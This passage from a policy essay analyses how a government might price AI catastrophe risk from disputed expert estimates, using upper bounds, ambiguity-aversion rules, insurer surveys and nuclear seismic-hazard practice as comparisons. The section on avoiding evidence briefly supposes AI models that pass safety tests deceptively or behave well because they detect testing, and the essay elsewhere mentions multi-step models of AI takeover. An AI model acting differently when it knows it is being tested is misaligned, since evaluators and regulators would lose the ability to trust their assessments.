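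US rules for commercial space launches use a much lower probability threshold. A launch company must insure against its maximum probable loss, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates for each launch. For harm to the public, eCFR's *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* defines this as the largest loss with at least a one-in-ten-million chance. For government property and personnel, the threshold is one in 100,000. FAA's *Financial Responsibility* notes that larger losses remain possible.

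FAA (2021) describes how the agency used to put a dollar value on a crash. It estimated casualties from falling debris using population density, multiplied the estimate by 1.5 near the launch site to account for fires and collapsed buildings, and valued each casualty at $3 million. The launch company never needs more than $500 million of cover for the public and $100 million for government property, whatever the calculation gives. It needs less if the world's insurers do not offer that much at a reasonable cost.

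The launch rule determines how much insurance a company buys, not its price. A $500 million loss with a one-in-ten-million chance adds only $50 to the expected cost of a launch, so it can be cheap to require cover for even very unlikely losses. A similar rule for AI would avoid much of the dispute over probabilities. The lowest estimate on the nine-expert panel, 0.001%, is still a hundred times the launch threshold, so the developer would have to insure the $100 billion loss under all nine estimates. But the insurer would still need a probability to set the premium.

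European banks add their caution as a separate amount. Some use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default, which affects how much capital they must hold. Under the EBA's *Guidelines on PD estimation, LGD estimation and the treatment of defaulted exposures* (2017), issued by the European Banking Authority, a bank makes its best estimate and then adds a margin of conservatism. The margin is the sum of three amounts:

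- an amount for flaws in data or methods, such as missing default dates
- an amount for changes that make past data a poor guide, such as new lending standards
- an amount for general estimation error, which must always be above zero.

A bank can reduce the first two amounts to zero by fixing the problems behind them. The guidelines set no percentile for the third. EU law requires a bank with less data to be more cautious, but EBA (2026) reports that banks measure estimation error in such different ways that their results are hard to compare. It also reports that some methods can be too conservative for loans that rarely default. The EBA is considering a standard approach.

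Suppose a bank has made 100 independent loans and none has defaulted. From those data alone, its best estimate of the default rate is zero. The upper confidence limit is 1.4% at the 75% level, 3.0% at 95% and 4.5% at 99%, so the limit depends heavily on the chosen level.

This problem is worse for AI catastrophes. If seven developers had each operated for four years without a catastrophe, the same method would give an upper 95% limit of about 10% per developer per year. That is roughly 500 times the 0.02% obtained by dividing the LEAP experts' yearly risk under rapid progress equally among seven developers. The limit is high only because the record is short, and even a long record would be weak evidence about systems unlike those in it.

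### Do upper bounds direct effort to the wrong risks?

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser attacked the EPA's practice, mainly on the grounds that upper bounds exaggerate some risks more than others. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but regulators overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and regulators who restrict B may drive people to use more of A.

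Upper bounds usually exaggerate the least understood risks the most. Estimates of how many lives air bags would save differed by about a factor of two, while estimates for carcinogens routinely differed by a factor of 100 or more. Using upper bounds therefore favours action against carcinogens even if air bags would save more lives.

The EPA's 1985 decision to cut lead in petrol shows how this could happen. Critics warned that the change might increase emissions of benzene, a carcinogen. The agency had estimated benzene's risk cautiously, by extrapolating from workers exposed to concentrations more than 1,000 times higher, but it had counted only well-documented harms from lead. The mismatch did no damage here because the benzene estimate for service stations was below four cancer cases a year, while cutting lead might prevent 5,000 deaths a year.

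A charge on AI developers could cause the same distortion. Suppose all 100 experts on a panel put the risk of catastrophe from a familiar type of system at 2%. For a new type, 90 experts say 0.1% and ten say 10%, so the mean is 1.1% and the 95th percentile is 10%. If a catastrophe would cause a $100 billion loss, a charge based on the 95th percentile would be $2 billion for the familiar system and $10 billion for the new one. A developer could save $8 billion by choosing the familiar system, even though its expected harm is nearly twice as high.

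Finkel, in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative?*, accepts that caution can distort comparisons between risks, but argues that cancer estimates are less cautious than critics think. These estimates often leave out exposures, such as chemicals inhaled from hot tap water in the shower. They are also based on the assumption that people vary no more in sensitivity than inbred laboratory animals do. One research group found that, for about two dozen substances with reasonably reliable data on both humans and animals, cautious extrapolation from animals agreed fairly well, on average, with the actual effect on humans.

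Finkel also cites a study of the solvent methylene chloride. The EPA had cut its estimate of the solvent's potency by a factor of nine. The study found that a true 95th-percentile estimate might have been 1.5 times the old one.

This is good evidence that an estimate can sound cautious without being too high. It does not show that high estimates of AI risk are about right, because nobody can check them in the same way. It also does not resolve the complaint about comparisons, because even if upper bounds were accurate on average, a government could still overcharge one developer and undercharge another.

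### Multiplying cautious estimates

Nichols and Zeckhauser also complain that overestimates compound when analysts calculate a risk by multiplying several factors. If analysts set each of five independent factors at twice its expected value, they get 32 times the expected risk. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried only two values for each of three factors, and their highest risk estimate was 35,000 times their lowest.

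The same thing can happen with an estimate of AI misuse. Suppose the central estimates are that ten groups a year will try to use a model for a major attack, that each has a 0.2% chance of getting enough help from it, and that an attempt with such help has a 1% chance of success. Multiplying these gives a yearly risk of 0.02%. Suppose also that the three factors are independent and lognormal, and that the natural logarithm of each has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of each distribution lies within a factor of 2.7 of its median.

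The 95th percentile of each factor is exp(1.645) ≈ 5.2 times its median, so multiplying the three percentiles gives 139 times the median risk. But the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is √3, not 3, because high values of one factor often coincide with low values of another. The 95th percentile of the product is therefore exp(1.645 × √3) ≈ 17 times the median. The table gives the charge for a $100 billion loss.

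| Basis for the charge | Yearly risk | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.02% | $20 million |
| Mean | 0.09% | $90 million |
| 95th percentile of the product | 0.35% | $345 million |
| Product of the three 95th percentiles | 2.8% | $2.8 billion |

The last charge is eight times the true 95th percentile and 31 times the mean. It is at the 99.8th percentile of the product, so a government that meant to accept a one-in-twenty chance of setting the figure too low would have accepted a chance of only about one in 450.

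Finkel answers that many uncertain quantities have a long upper tail, which pulls the mean up towards the cautious estimates. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about a fifth of the homes exceeded that level. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, an appendix to a 1994 National Academies report on risk assessment, develops the point. If a quantity is uncertain by a factor of 25 in either direction, its mean and its 95th percentile are nearly equal. Multiplying the 95th percentiles of three such quantities gives only about 1.4 times the mean of their product, compared with 31 times in the AI example.

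Both sides have the mathematics right, so which estimate is better depends on how uncertain each factor is. For AI, Nichols and Zeckhauser often have the stronger case, because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A step uncertain by a factor of 25 has a 95th percentile about 200 times its median, which is possible only if the median is below 0.5%. The steps in models of AI takeover usually have much higher probabilities. The six central answers in Bates's survey multiplied to 18.7%, which implies about 76% for a typical step.

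Multiplying the upper bounds for each step could easily give such a model an upper bound above one half. If each of six steps has a central estimate of 50% and a 95th percentile of 90%, the central estimates multiply to 1.6% and the upper bounds to 53%. If the steps' uncertainties are independent, the chance that all six probabilities reach their 95th percentiles is one in 64 million. If the same doubt affects every step, so that all six are high or low together, 53% is the 95th percentile of the product. The answers in Bates's survey were correlated across steps, which suggests that the uncertainties are partly dependent. A government should therefore simulate the whole model, including these correlations, and take a percentile only of the final result.

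### When one error costs more than the other

Defenders of caution also argue that underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it. The National Academies appendix gives the example of a traveller who would rather reach the airport ten minutes early than ten minutes late. If each minute late is 19 times as bad as each minute early, the traveller should allow for the 95th percentile of journey times, and so be late on only 5% of trips. If a late minute is nine times as bad, the 90th percentile is enough. The right percentile therefore depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

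A charge based on the mean risk already accounts for human extinction if the formula values that loss in full. The fact that the government can lower the charge next year or even refund it, while nobody can reverse extinction, does not by itself justify a higher charge. Nichols and Zeckhauser illustrate this with two chemicals. The first has a 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of cancer. The second has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a 1-in-1,000 risk, so its overall risk is 1 in 20,000. Someone who chooses the first chemical to avoid the second's worst case doubles their risk of cancer. The cancer is equally bad whichever chemical causes it, so only its probability should matter.

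The same reasoning applies to extinction, which would be equally irreversible whether a sceptical or a worried expert had been right about its probability. Overcharging can also do permanent harm, for instance by delaying an AI system that would have found a treatment for a fatal disease. Some theories of choice favour planning for the worst case, but the size of the loss is not enough to justify doing so.

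The argument from irreversibility is stronger when the formula undervalues the harm. Suppose the law caps the loss at $100 billion, although a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The nine-expert panel's mean estimate is 9.7%, so the expected harm is $97 billion, but a charge based on the mean would collect only $9.7 billion. A charge based on the highest estimate, 60%, would collect $60 billion. That is closer to the expected harm, but only by luck, because the gap between the two estimates is unrelated to how much harm the cap leaves out. If the legislature thinks the charge is too low, it can raise the cap.

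An upper bound above one half also makes it hard to tell developers apart. Suppose 90 of 100 experts put a careful developer's risk at 0.1% and a careless one's at 20%, while the other ten put both at 60%. The mean estimates are 6.1% and 24%, but the 95th percentile is 60% for each, so both developers would pay $60 billion for a $100 billion loss. Cancer regulators seldom face this problem. The risks they estimate are usually 1 in 10,000 or less, so even if they overestimate one tenfold, they can still give a greater risk a higher estimate.

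The National Academies appendix would limit such extremes by using the most cautious model that knowledgeable scientists consider plausible. The EPA would abandon a cautious assumption only once persuasive evidence had produced a consensus against it. For AI, the government would have to decide who counts as knowledgeable before it could decide whether 60% is plausible. If it included both Yampolskiy and LeCun, consensus would be unlikely, and a high starting figure could stay in place for years.

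The appendix gives a more practical reason to use upper bounds in screening, where regulators look for risks too small to need a full assessment. Suppose a quick review puts even the 95th percentile of a small developer's risk at one in a million. For a $100 billion loss, the charge would be at most $100,000. If a full expert panel would cost $1 million, the government could exempt the developer without estimating the risk more precisely.

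## What does ambiguity aversion add to a charge?

A government could also add a margin to the experts' mean estimate to account for their disagreement, as an ambiguity-averse person would. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) call such aversion ubiquitous in their review of the research, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*.

### Ellsberg's urn

The classic illustration dates from 1961. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, imagined an urn holding 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and the bets pay as follows:

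| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring I to II implies that red is more likely than black, while preferring IV to III implies the opposite, since yellow pays the same in III and IV. The odds are known for both preferred bets, at one in three for I and two in three for IV.

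The usual choices break the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, one of the axioms behind charging on the mean. Under this principle, the choice between two bets should not depend on outcomes where both pay the same. Ellsberg put the bets to colleagues informally, not in a controlled experiment. Some obeyed the principle, including the economist Paul Samuelson, but others, Savage among them, broke it and stood by their choices after reflection.

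### Three rules and what they charge

Theorists have since expressed this aversion as formal rules. The examples below apply those rules to a $100 billion loss and the nine-expert panel's estimates, which run from 0.001% to 60% with a mean of 9.7%.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the worst-case rule in 1989. A decision-maker who considers several probabilities reasonable judges each action by the one that makes it look worst:

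charge = L × highest reasonable p

If the government considers all nine estimates reasonable, the charge is $60 billion. This is the same as a charge based on the highest estimate, and it has the same weaknesses.

A mixture rule puts a weight e on the worst case and the rest on the mean:

charge = L × [e × highest p + (1 − e) × mean p]

With e = 0.2, the charging figure is 19.8% and the charge is $19.8 billion. The most worried expert's share of the total weight rises from 11% to 29%. Ellsberg proposed a rule of this form and illustrated it with a weight of three-quarters on the worst case, which would make the charge $47.4 billion. If the best guess for the urn is that black and yellow are equally likely, the four bets are worth $33, $8, $42 and $67 under that weight, which is consistent with the choices people usually make. Ellsberg expected the weight to fall as people became more confident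 in their best guess.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth rule in 2005. In its exponential form, where t is the degree of aversion, it gives:

charge = (1/t) × ln[average of exp(t × p × L)]

The exponential gives high estimates extra influence. When tL is 5, the expert who says 60% contributes exp(3), or about 20.1, while seven of the other eight contribute less than 1.3 each. The nine terms average 3.36. The logarithm of that is 1.21, and dividing by 5 gives 24.2%, so the charge is $24.2 billion.

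| tL | Equivalent probability | Charge for a $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 9.7% | $9.7 billion |
| 1 | 11.7% | $11.7 billion |
| 5 | 24.2% | $24.2 billion |
| 20 | 49.0% | $49.0 billion |
| 100 | 57.8% | $57.8 billion |

When t is small, the margin above the mean is roughly t/2 times the variance of the experts' expected losses, so it is zero if the experts agree.

The exponential form also links the smooth rule to robust control, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought into economics to find policies that still work when the model behind them is wrong. The government can imagine an opponent who shifts weight between the experts to make the expected loss as high as possible, but who faces a penalty for moving far from equal weights. With tL at 5, the opponent raises the most worried expert's weight from 11% to 66%, which lifts the weighted mean to 42%. Subtracting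 the penalty of 18 percentage points gives 24%, the same as under the smooth rule. A larger t means a smaller penalty, and so more distrust of the equal weights.

One drawback of this form is that the charge rises faster than the loss. If t stays at the value that makes tL equal 5 for a $100 billion loss, the charge is $2.3 billion for a $20 billion loss and $196 billion for a $400 billion loss. The second loss is 20 times the first, but its charge is about 84 times as large. A legislature that raised its cap on the harm would therefore also raise the margin for ambiguity, perhaps without meaning to.

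### How much more do insurers charge?

Researchers have tested several times how insurers price disputed risks. For *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) wrote to the 1,165 North American members of an actuaries' society and analysed 463 replies. Each actuary set the price of a warranty on a computer part that would cost $100 to repair. In some versions, experts agreed on the probability of a breakdown. In others, the best estimate was the same, but experts disagreed and the actuary was to have no confidence in it. A higher price when experts disagreed therefore could not come from a higher average.

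The results below are average ratios of expected loss to price, so a lower number means a more expensive warranty.

| Type of breakdown | Known probability | Ambiguous probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independent across computers | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| All computers fail or none do | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The second row is closer to an AI catastrophe, because a single flaw causes the whole loss. It is also the better test of ambiguity aversion. When breakdowns are independent, doubt about the probability makes total claims more variable, so an insurer that dislikes variable claims has a reason to charge more even if it is not averse to ambiguity. When all the computers fail together, the doubt adds no variability, so standard theory predicts the same price in both columns.

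*Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) gives median prices from the same survey for a shared flaw in 100,000 computers. A dollar of premium bought $82 of cover when the probability was a known 1%, but only $9 when the 1% was ambiguous, a price that would be fair if the probability were 11.1%. At a probability of 10%, ambiguity reduced the cover only from $8 to $4. Between 14 and 22 actuaries answered each version, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern fits earlier experiments. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1989) found that aversion to ambiguity weakened as the probability of a loss rose, and that people in the role of consumers preferred ambiguity when a loss was likely.

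Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price, and received 171 questionnaires from 43 companies. For a 1% chance that an underground chemical tank would leak and cost $1 million, the average answers imply a premium of $17,500 when experts agreed on the probability and $27,000 when they did not, an increase of 54%. If the size of the loss was also uncertain, the premium was $32,300. For an earthquake, ambiguity about the probability raised the premium by only 19%. Among 123 reinsurers, who insure other insurers, the increase ranged from 26% to 69%. Only 9% of the reinsurers surveyed replied, and nobody in these surveys had money at stake.

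### Vagueness and conflict

These surveys cannot show whether insurers dislike vague estimates or conflicting ones, because the ambiguous versions described both disagreement and uncertainty. *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) separated the two. The study asked 80 US insurers, most of them actuaries, to price a year of home insurance against fire, flood or hurricane damage that would lead to $100,000 in claims. Two modelling firms supplied the probabilities.

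| | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean premium | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |
| Median premium | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,925 |

Insurers charged 25% more for vague estimates and 30% more for conflicting ones, measured by geometric means. Most of this increase may come from averaging the estimates rather than from ambiguity aversion. The experiment used 1% as the neutral figure because it is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%. Their arithmetic mean is 1.25%, so an insurer that used that average would charge 25% more even without ambiguity aversion.

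The geometric mean premium was 28% above the expected loss of $1,250 when the firms agreed, 28% above it when their estimates were vague, and 33% above it when their estimates conflicted. The medians varied more, with no margin when the firms agreed, 20% when they were vague and 54% when they conflicted. Cabantous and colleagues tested for the effect of averaging, but they used an expected loss of $1,125, which makes the margins for ambiguity look $125 larger than they were.

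The evidence that conflict raises premiums more than vagueness does is mixed. The overall difference in this experiment was 4.5% and not statistically significant. Insurers charged more for conflict than for vagueness when the risk was a flood or hurricane, but significantly less when it was a fire. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007), an earlier survey of 78 French actuaries, did find higher premiums for conflict.

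Conflict between experts may also make insurers doubt them. When the firms disagreed about fires, for which insurers have plenty of data, 44% of respondents thought at least one firm had done poor work, compared with 15% when the firms agreed. For hurricanes, disagreement did not raise the share. An AI catastrophe is like a hurricane in that nobody expects the experts to agree. In interviews by Kunreuther and colleagues, reinsurers said they would probably still cover a risk on which experts disagreed, perhaps at a higher price. But they tended to refuse cover at any price if they doubted the quality of the information.

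A government could set one margin for uncertainty within each expert's estimate and another for disagreement between experts. In *Decisions with conflicting and imprecise information*, Gajdos and Vergnaud developed a two-step model that adjusts each expert's estimate for its vagueness and then combines the results. Suppose one expert's best estimate is 1%, with a reasonable worst case of 1.9%, and another's is 10%, with a worst case of 15%. The mean of the best estimates is 5.5%. Putting a weight of 0.2 on each expert's worst case and the rest on the best estimate gives 1.2% and 11%, with a mean of 6.1%. Putting a weight of 0.2 on the more worried expert's 11% and the rest on that mean raises the estimate used for the charge to 7.1%. Both steps could matter for AI, because uncertainty within each expert and disagreement between experts contributed about equally to the variation in forecasts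 in the LEAP surveys.

### Insurers have reasons that a government may lack

An insurer can be right to charge for ambiguity even if it cares only about profit. Dietz and Walker (2017), in *Ambiguity and Insurance*, model an insurer that must keep its risk of ruin low. If estimates of that risk differ widely, a cautious insurer holds more capital and passes the cost on to its customers.

Competition gives insurers another reason to charge more when the risk is ambiguous. Suppose the true risk is 2% and five insurers estimate it at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%. If each charges its own estimate, the customer will buy from the insurer with the 0.5% estimate, and that insurer will lose money. Insurers that foresee this "winner's curse" add a margin, which should be larger when estimates are further apart. Managers may also be cautious because an insolvency can ruin their careers.

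If the law made developers buy private insurance, their premiums would probably include a margin for ambiguity, whatever the government thought of it. That margin would cover a real cost of supplying insurance. A government that levies a compulsory tax doesn't compete for customers or need to hold capital the way an insurer does, so it would need a separate justification for including the same margin in the tax.

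### The case for sharing the aversion

The obvious objection to adding any margin to the mean is that the mean already includes the worst estimate. Ellsberg imagined a critic asking, "Why are you double-counting the 'worst' possibilities?" He replied that someone with little confidence in a best guess can sensibly prefer actions that turn out tolerably well under every reasonable probability, even if their average outcome is somewhat worse.

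This reply is partly persuasive for an AI charge, because equal weights on a panel are usually a convention, not a considered judgment. Suppose the government suspects that the most worried expert on the nine-member panel deserves a weight of 30% instead of 11%. Using that weight would raise the mean to about 20%, almost the same as under the mixture rule with e = 0.2. But if the government has grounds for its suspicion, it can change the weights openly. Ambiguity aversion adds something beyond reweighting only when the government has no better set of weights and still wants protection against having chosen badly.

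Economists have tried the same idea on climate policy, with results that depend on where the ambiguity lies:

- Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, added the smooth rule to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. Ambiguity aversion raised the value of cutting emissions, by a very large amount in some plausible cases.
- Lemoine and Traeger (2016), in *Ambiguous Tipping Points*, applied it to the unknown temperature at which the climate might change abruptly. It raised the best carbon tax only slightly.

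*Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks Under Model Uncertainty Aversion* (Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, 2017) helps explain why the effect varies. Climate experts disagree about catastrophes much as AI experts do. Of 12 climate scientists interviewed by Zickfeld and colleagues for a 2007 study, eight saw a real chance that warming of 4°C by 2100 would trigger a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation, and three of those put it above 40%. Berger and colleagues found that the best level of emission cuts depends mainly on how such disagreement changes as emissions fall, so wide disagreement alone is not enough to justify much larger cuts.

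Ambiguity aversion also favours precautions by an AI developer that persuade the most worried experts. Suppose two experts put the risk of a $100 billion loss at 5% and 9%, and the government uses the mixture rule with e = 0.2. The charge is then $7.4 billion. A safety measure that lowers the more worried expert's estimate from 9% to 5% would cut the charge by $2.4 billion. One that lowers the other expert's estimate from 5% to 1% would cut it by only $1.6 billion, although both measures reduce the mean estimate by two percentage points.

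### Caution about AI or caution about everything?

Ellsberg noticed that the rule tends to favour familiar activities over innovations, even when the familiar ones are very risky. A charge could make this bias worse if it included the ambiguous risks that AI adds but not those it removes.

Suppose experts disagree about whether the yearly risk of a terrible pandemic is 1% or 9%. An AI system would halve that risk but add a danger of its own, which they put at either 0% or 2%. If we add the two risks, which is close enough here, the system reduces the total by 1.5 percentage points on average (from 5% to 3.5%) and by 2.5 points in the worst case (from 9% to 6.5%). A government that dislikes ambiguity should therefore value the system more than one that considers only the averages. But if it applies the worst-case rule to the AI danger alone, it will double the developer's charge, from 1% of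 the loss to 2%.

A margin for ambiguity is easier to defend if the government also applies it to the benefits, for instance through a subsidy for defences against pandemics. Otherwise the charge reflects caution about AI in particular rather than about uncertain risks in general.

### Changing one's mind and avoiding evidence

Critics also argue that ambiguity-averse people can make plans that they later want to abandon. Someone who applies the worst-case rule to Ellsberg's urn values Bet IV, on black or yellow, at $67 because exactly two-thirds of the balls win. They value Bet III, on red or yellow, at only $33 because the urn might hold no yellow balls, so they choose IV.

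Now suppose they learn that the ball is not yellow. The chance of red is then at least one in three and could be close to certainty, while the chance of black could be zero. They would now rather bet on red than black. But choosing IV and switching to red whenever the ball is not yellow amounts to choosing III, which they had rejected. If they know they will switch, they should be willing to pay up to $33 to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow.

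Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, consider this aversion to free information absurd. A worst-case charge could give an AI developer the same aversion. Suppose two experts both put a developer's risk at 5%, but they disagree about what a new safety test would show. A pass would lower the first expert's estimate to 1% and raise the second's to 9%, perhaps because the second thinks that only a deceptive model would pass. A failure would do the reverse, and both experts consider the two results equally likely. Whatever the result, the worst-case charge for a $100 billion loss would rise from $5 billion to $9 billion, so the developer would be better off not running the test. A charge on the mean estimate would stay at $5 billion.

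Defenders can reply that people who foresee such a change of mind can commit themselves in advance. A legislature could likewise decide before a test how each possible result will affect the charge, but it would then have to stick to that decision even if the formula later gave a different charge. Defenders can also say that the example is unusual, since a good test normally brings experts closer to agreement. That is true of most product testing, but less certain for AI systems that may behave well because they can tell they are being tested.

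### Is the aversion a mistake?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn experiment come from a habit that works in ordinary life. A stranger who offers a bet with hidden odds may have rigged it, so people learn to be suspicious, and they stay suspicious in experiments where nothing is rigged.

A government has reason to be suspicious of developers, because they know more about their systems and benefit from low estimates. But the grounds for that suspicion are evidence about the probability. If a panel relies on test results that a developer selected, the experts should raise their estimates to allow for the selection. Adding a margin as well would count the same suspicion twice.

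Confusion is a less convincing explanation for ambiguity aversion. If people avoided ambiguity only because they found it complicated, experts in probability should show little aversion. *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, by Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, found that the aversion persists among sophisticated subjects. According to Bocconi University, these subjects included 84 professional actuaries at a conference in Berlin, with an average of 13 years' experience. Complexity explained part of the aversion only among less sophisticated subjects.

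This makes it hard to dismiss the aversion as a mistake, but it doesn't show that a government should adopt it. Many people who understand a bet would still rather not take it, and they are entitled to that preference when the money is their own. A charge that includes it imposes the preference on developers and their customers. People's choices are also an awkward guide, since participants in the 1989 experiments preferred ambiguity when, as consumers, they priced insurance against likely losses. A government that copied them in full would have to give a discount for disagreement about high risks.

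### Who would choose the degree of aversion?

No fact about AI determines e or t, so an expert panel has no special authority to choose them. The choice belongs with the legislature, or a regulator it delegates to. Either would need some evidence to keep the choice from being arbitrary.

Insurers' practice is a poor basis for deciding how much to add to a charge for ambiguity. Hogarth and Kunreuther found little guidance on this in the actuarial literature, and the actuaries in their 1992 survey made up their own adjustments. One added a "20% hedge" to the expected loss, another raised it by 25%, and a third multiplied it by 100/70 for one ambiguous risk and by 100/80 for another.

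Experiments do not settle how much weight to give the worst case either. In the 2011 study by Cabantous and colleagues, the geometric means of the premiums for conflicting estimates imply a weight of about 0.07, after removing the margin that insurers charged even when the firms agreed. The medians imply a weight of 0.9. For the nine-expert panel, a weight of 0.07 gives a charge of about $13 billion, and 0.9 gives $55 billion.

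Another problem with the smooth rule is that t depends on the unit of money. The geometric means from the same experiment imply a t of about 0.0002 per dollar. For a $100 billion loss, tL would be about 20 million, and the charge would be almost the same as under the worst-case rule. The same degree of aversion that adds about $50 to the price of insuring a home would add $50 billion to the charge for a catastrophe.

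A better source would be a survey that asked the public to choose between programmes to prevent large disasters, some with agreed probabilities and some with disputed ones. Past decisions about other hazards could provide a check if regulators recorded both the spread of estimates and how much they were willing to spend. The mixture rule would be easier to use with such evidence than the exponential one, because e has no units and means the same thing whether the loss is a burnt house or a global catastrophe.

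## Which figure did nuclear regulators choose for earthquake hazard?

Nuclear regulators have faced a similar choice since the 1980s. Strong earthquakes near reactors are rare, the records are short, and expert panels have disagreed widely about the danger. The figure a regulator takes from those panels determines how much shaking a plant must withstand, which affects what it costs to build.

A hazard curve gives the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed each level of strength. For the Loviisa plant in Finland, *Valorization of probabilistic seismic hazard results in Finland* (Mäntyniemi, Malm and colleagues, 2023) puts the yearly probability of shaking above 0.1 g (a tenth of the acceleration of gravity) at about 1 in 83,000 on the median curve and 1 in 47,000 on the mean curve.

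Each of these curves summarises thousands of others. Analysts list rival assumptions about where earthquakes start, how often they happen and how much the ground shakes, and give each assumption a weight. Each combination produces its own curve, and the Loviisa analysis had 4,590 combinations. The regulator chooses a summary curve, such as the mean, and a yearly probability, such as 1 in 100,000. The plant must withstand the level of shaking on that curve at that probability.

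### Two American studies with similar medians

In the late 1980s, two organisations assessed earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States: the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which electricity companies fund. Their median hazard estimates for the same site usually differed by less than a factor of two, but Livermore's means were much higher. The engineer Allin Cornell compared the studies in 1992 and traced the gap between the means to the wider spread of Livermore's estimates, according to *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026).

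Livermore's mean was generally above the 85th percentile of its curves. If the estimates were lognormal, the mean was then at least 8.6 times the median. With the same median and half the spread, a mean 8.6 times the median would fall to 1.7 times the median.

The US Department of Energy (DOE), which had nuclear sites of its own, tried to find out why the studies differed. DOE's *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991* reports that the studies shared some experts and much of their input, but differed mainly in how they assessed uncertainty. The working group questioned whether the experts understood how to assess it.

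DOE also examined the influence of a single expert by plotting Livermore's mean for the Savannah River site, which DOE owns, with and without the answers of "attenuation expert 5", a specialist in how shaking weakens with distance. New draft work from Livermore cut the mean probability of shaking above about 0.2 g at the site by a factor of about eight. A charge based on that probability would have fallen by about seven-eighths, although nothing at the site had changed.

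The working group concluded that neither study's mean should guide design or serve as the only curve in a risk assessment. It doubted that estimates above the 85th percentile were realistic, though it admitted this view was controversial. It also doubted low estimates, because a comparison with past earthquakes suggested that some of EPRI's teams had underestimated earthquake frequency.

Cornell proposed multiplying a study's median by a mean-to-median ratio from other studies that had measured their uncertainty better. Under the interim rule in its *Seismic Hazard Position*, DOE also started from a median curve and applied fixed factors to it. If only one of the two studies covered the site, DOE first adjusted the curve by a factor of 1.2.

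A government could try Cornell's method on AI by borrowing the ratio of mean to median from another survey. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was about 3.2 times the median. Multiplying the nine-expert panel's median of 0.5% by that ratio would give a charging figure of 1.6%, compared with the panel's own mean of 9.7%. But the 2023 survey asked about a long-run total, so it is not a better measurement of the same uncertainty.

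### How the US regulator moved from the median to the mean

At first, designers often preferred the median. Savy, who worked at Livermore, recommended it for the design of one laboratory site. The NRC used it in a 1997 guide for new reactors, which set the design shaking at the level that had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being exceeded each year on the median curve.

NRC's *Identification and Characterization of Seismic Sources* (1995), a draft of that guide, explains how the staff arrived at the number. They chose 29 plants of fairly recent design and used Livermore's results to calculate the median yearly probability that shaking at each plant would exceed its design level. That probability was below 1 in 100,000 for half of the plants, so the staff made 1 in 100,000 the standard. They wanted new designs to be about as cautious as those the NRC had recently licensed.

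This explains the threshold better than the choice of the median. If the staff had used mean curves, the same 29 plants would have given a higher threshold, and a typical new plant would have needed about the same strength. The choice of curve would have mattered mainly at sites where the experts disagreed unusually much or little. The draft allowed for such sites by letting applicants argue for a different threshold, based partly on the gap between the mean and the median.

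The Association of Engineering Geologists objected to the whole approach, telling the NRC that it was very concerned about probabilities based on expert opinion. It wanted applicants to remain free to use the older deterministic method, in which engineers choose an earthquake to design for and usually ignore how often such an earthquake happens.

Calibrating the threshold to existing plants had a serious flaw. NRC's *Issue 199* reports that by 2004, preliminary results suggested the figure for the 29 plants had risen to about 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because scientists had revised their models of ground shaking. The 1995 draft called for recalculating the threshold after such a revision, which would have raised the permitted probability six- or sevenfold just as the danger began to look worse. An AI charge would have the same flaw if the government kept rescaling it to match what developers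 already spend on safety.

The NRC withdrew the guide in April 2010 (NRC, *Withdrawal of Regulatory Guide*, 2010). That August, its staff finished assessing 96 operating reactors using mean hazard curves from EPRI, Livermore and the US Geological Survey. They estimated that each reactor had at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of core damage from an earthquake.

Analysts who use a single hazard curve to estimate the risk of core damage prefer the mean curve because they want an expected value. To calculate the risk, an analyst multiplies the yearly frequency of each level of shaking by the chance that the plant fails at that level, then adds the results. In an example from Mäntyniemi and colleagues, shaking between 0.45 g and 0.55 g has a frequency of 0.0011 a year and melts the core half the time, so it contributes 0.00055 meltdowns a year.

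An AI charge also multiplies a probability by a harm, so it is closer to this calculation than to a design rule. The NRC's later practice is therefore better evidence for how to set a charge than its 1997 guide. DOE's experience is a reason for caution, because its working group rejected mean estimates even for risk assessment when it distrusted the highest estimates.

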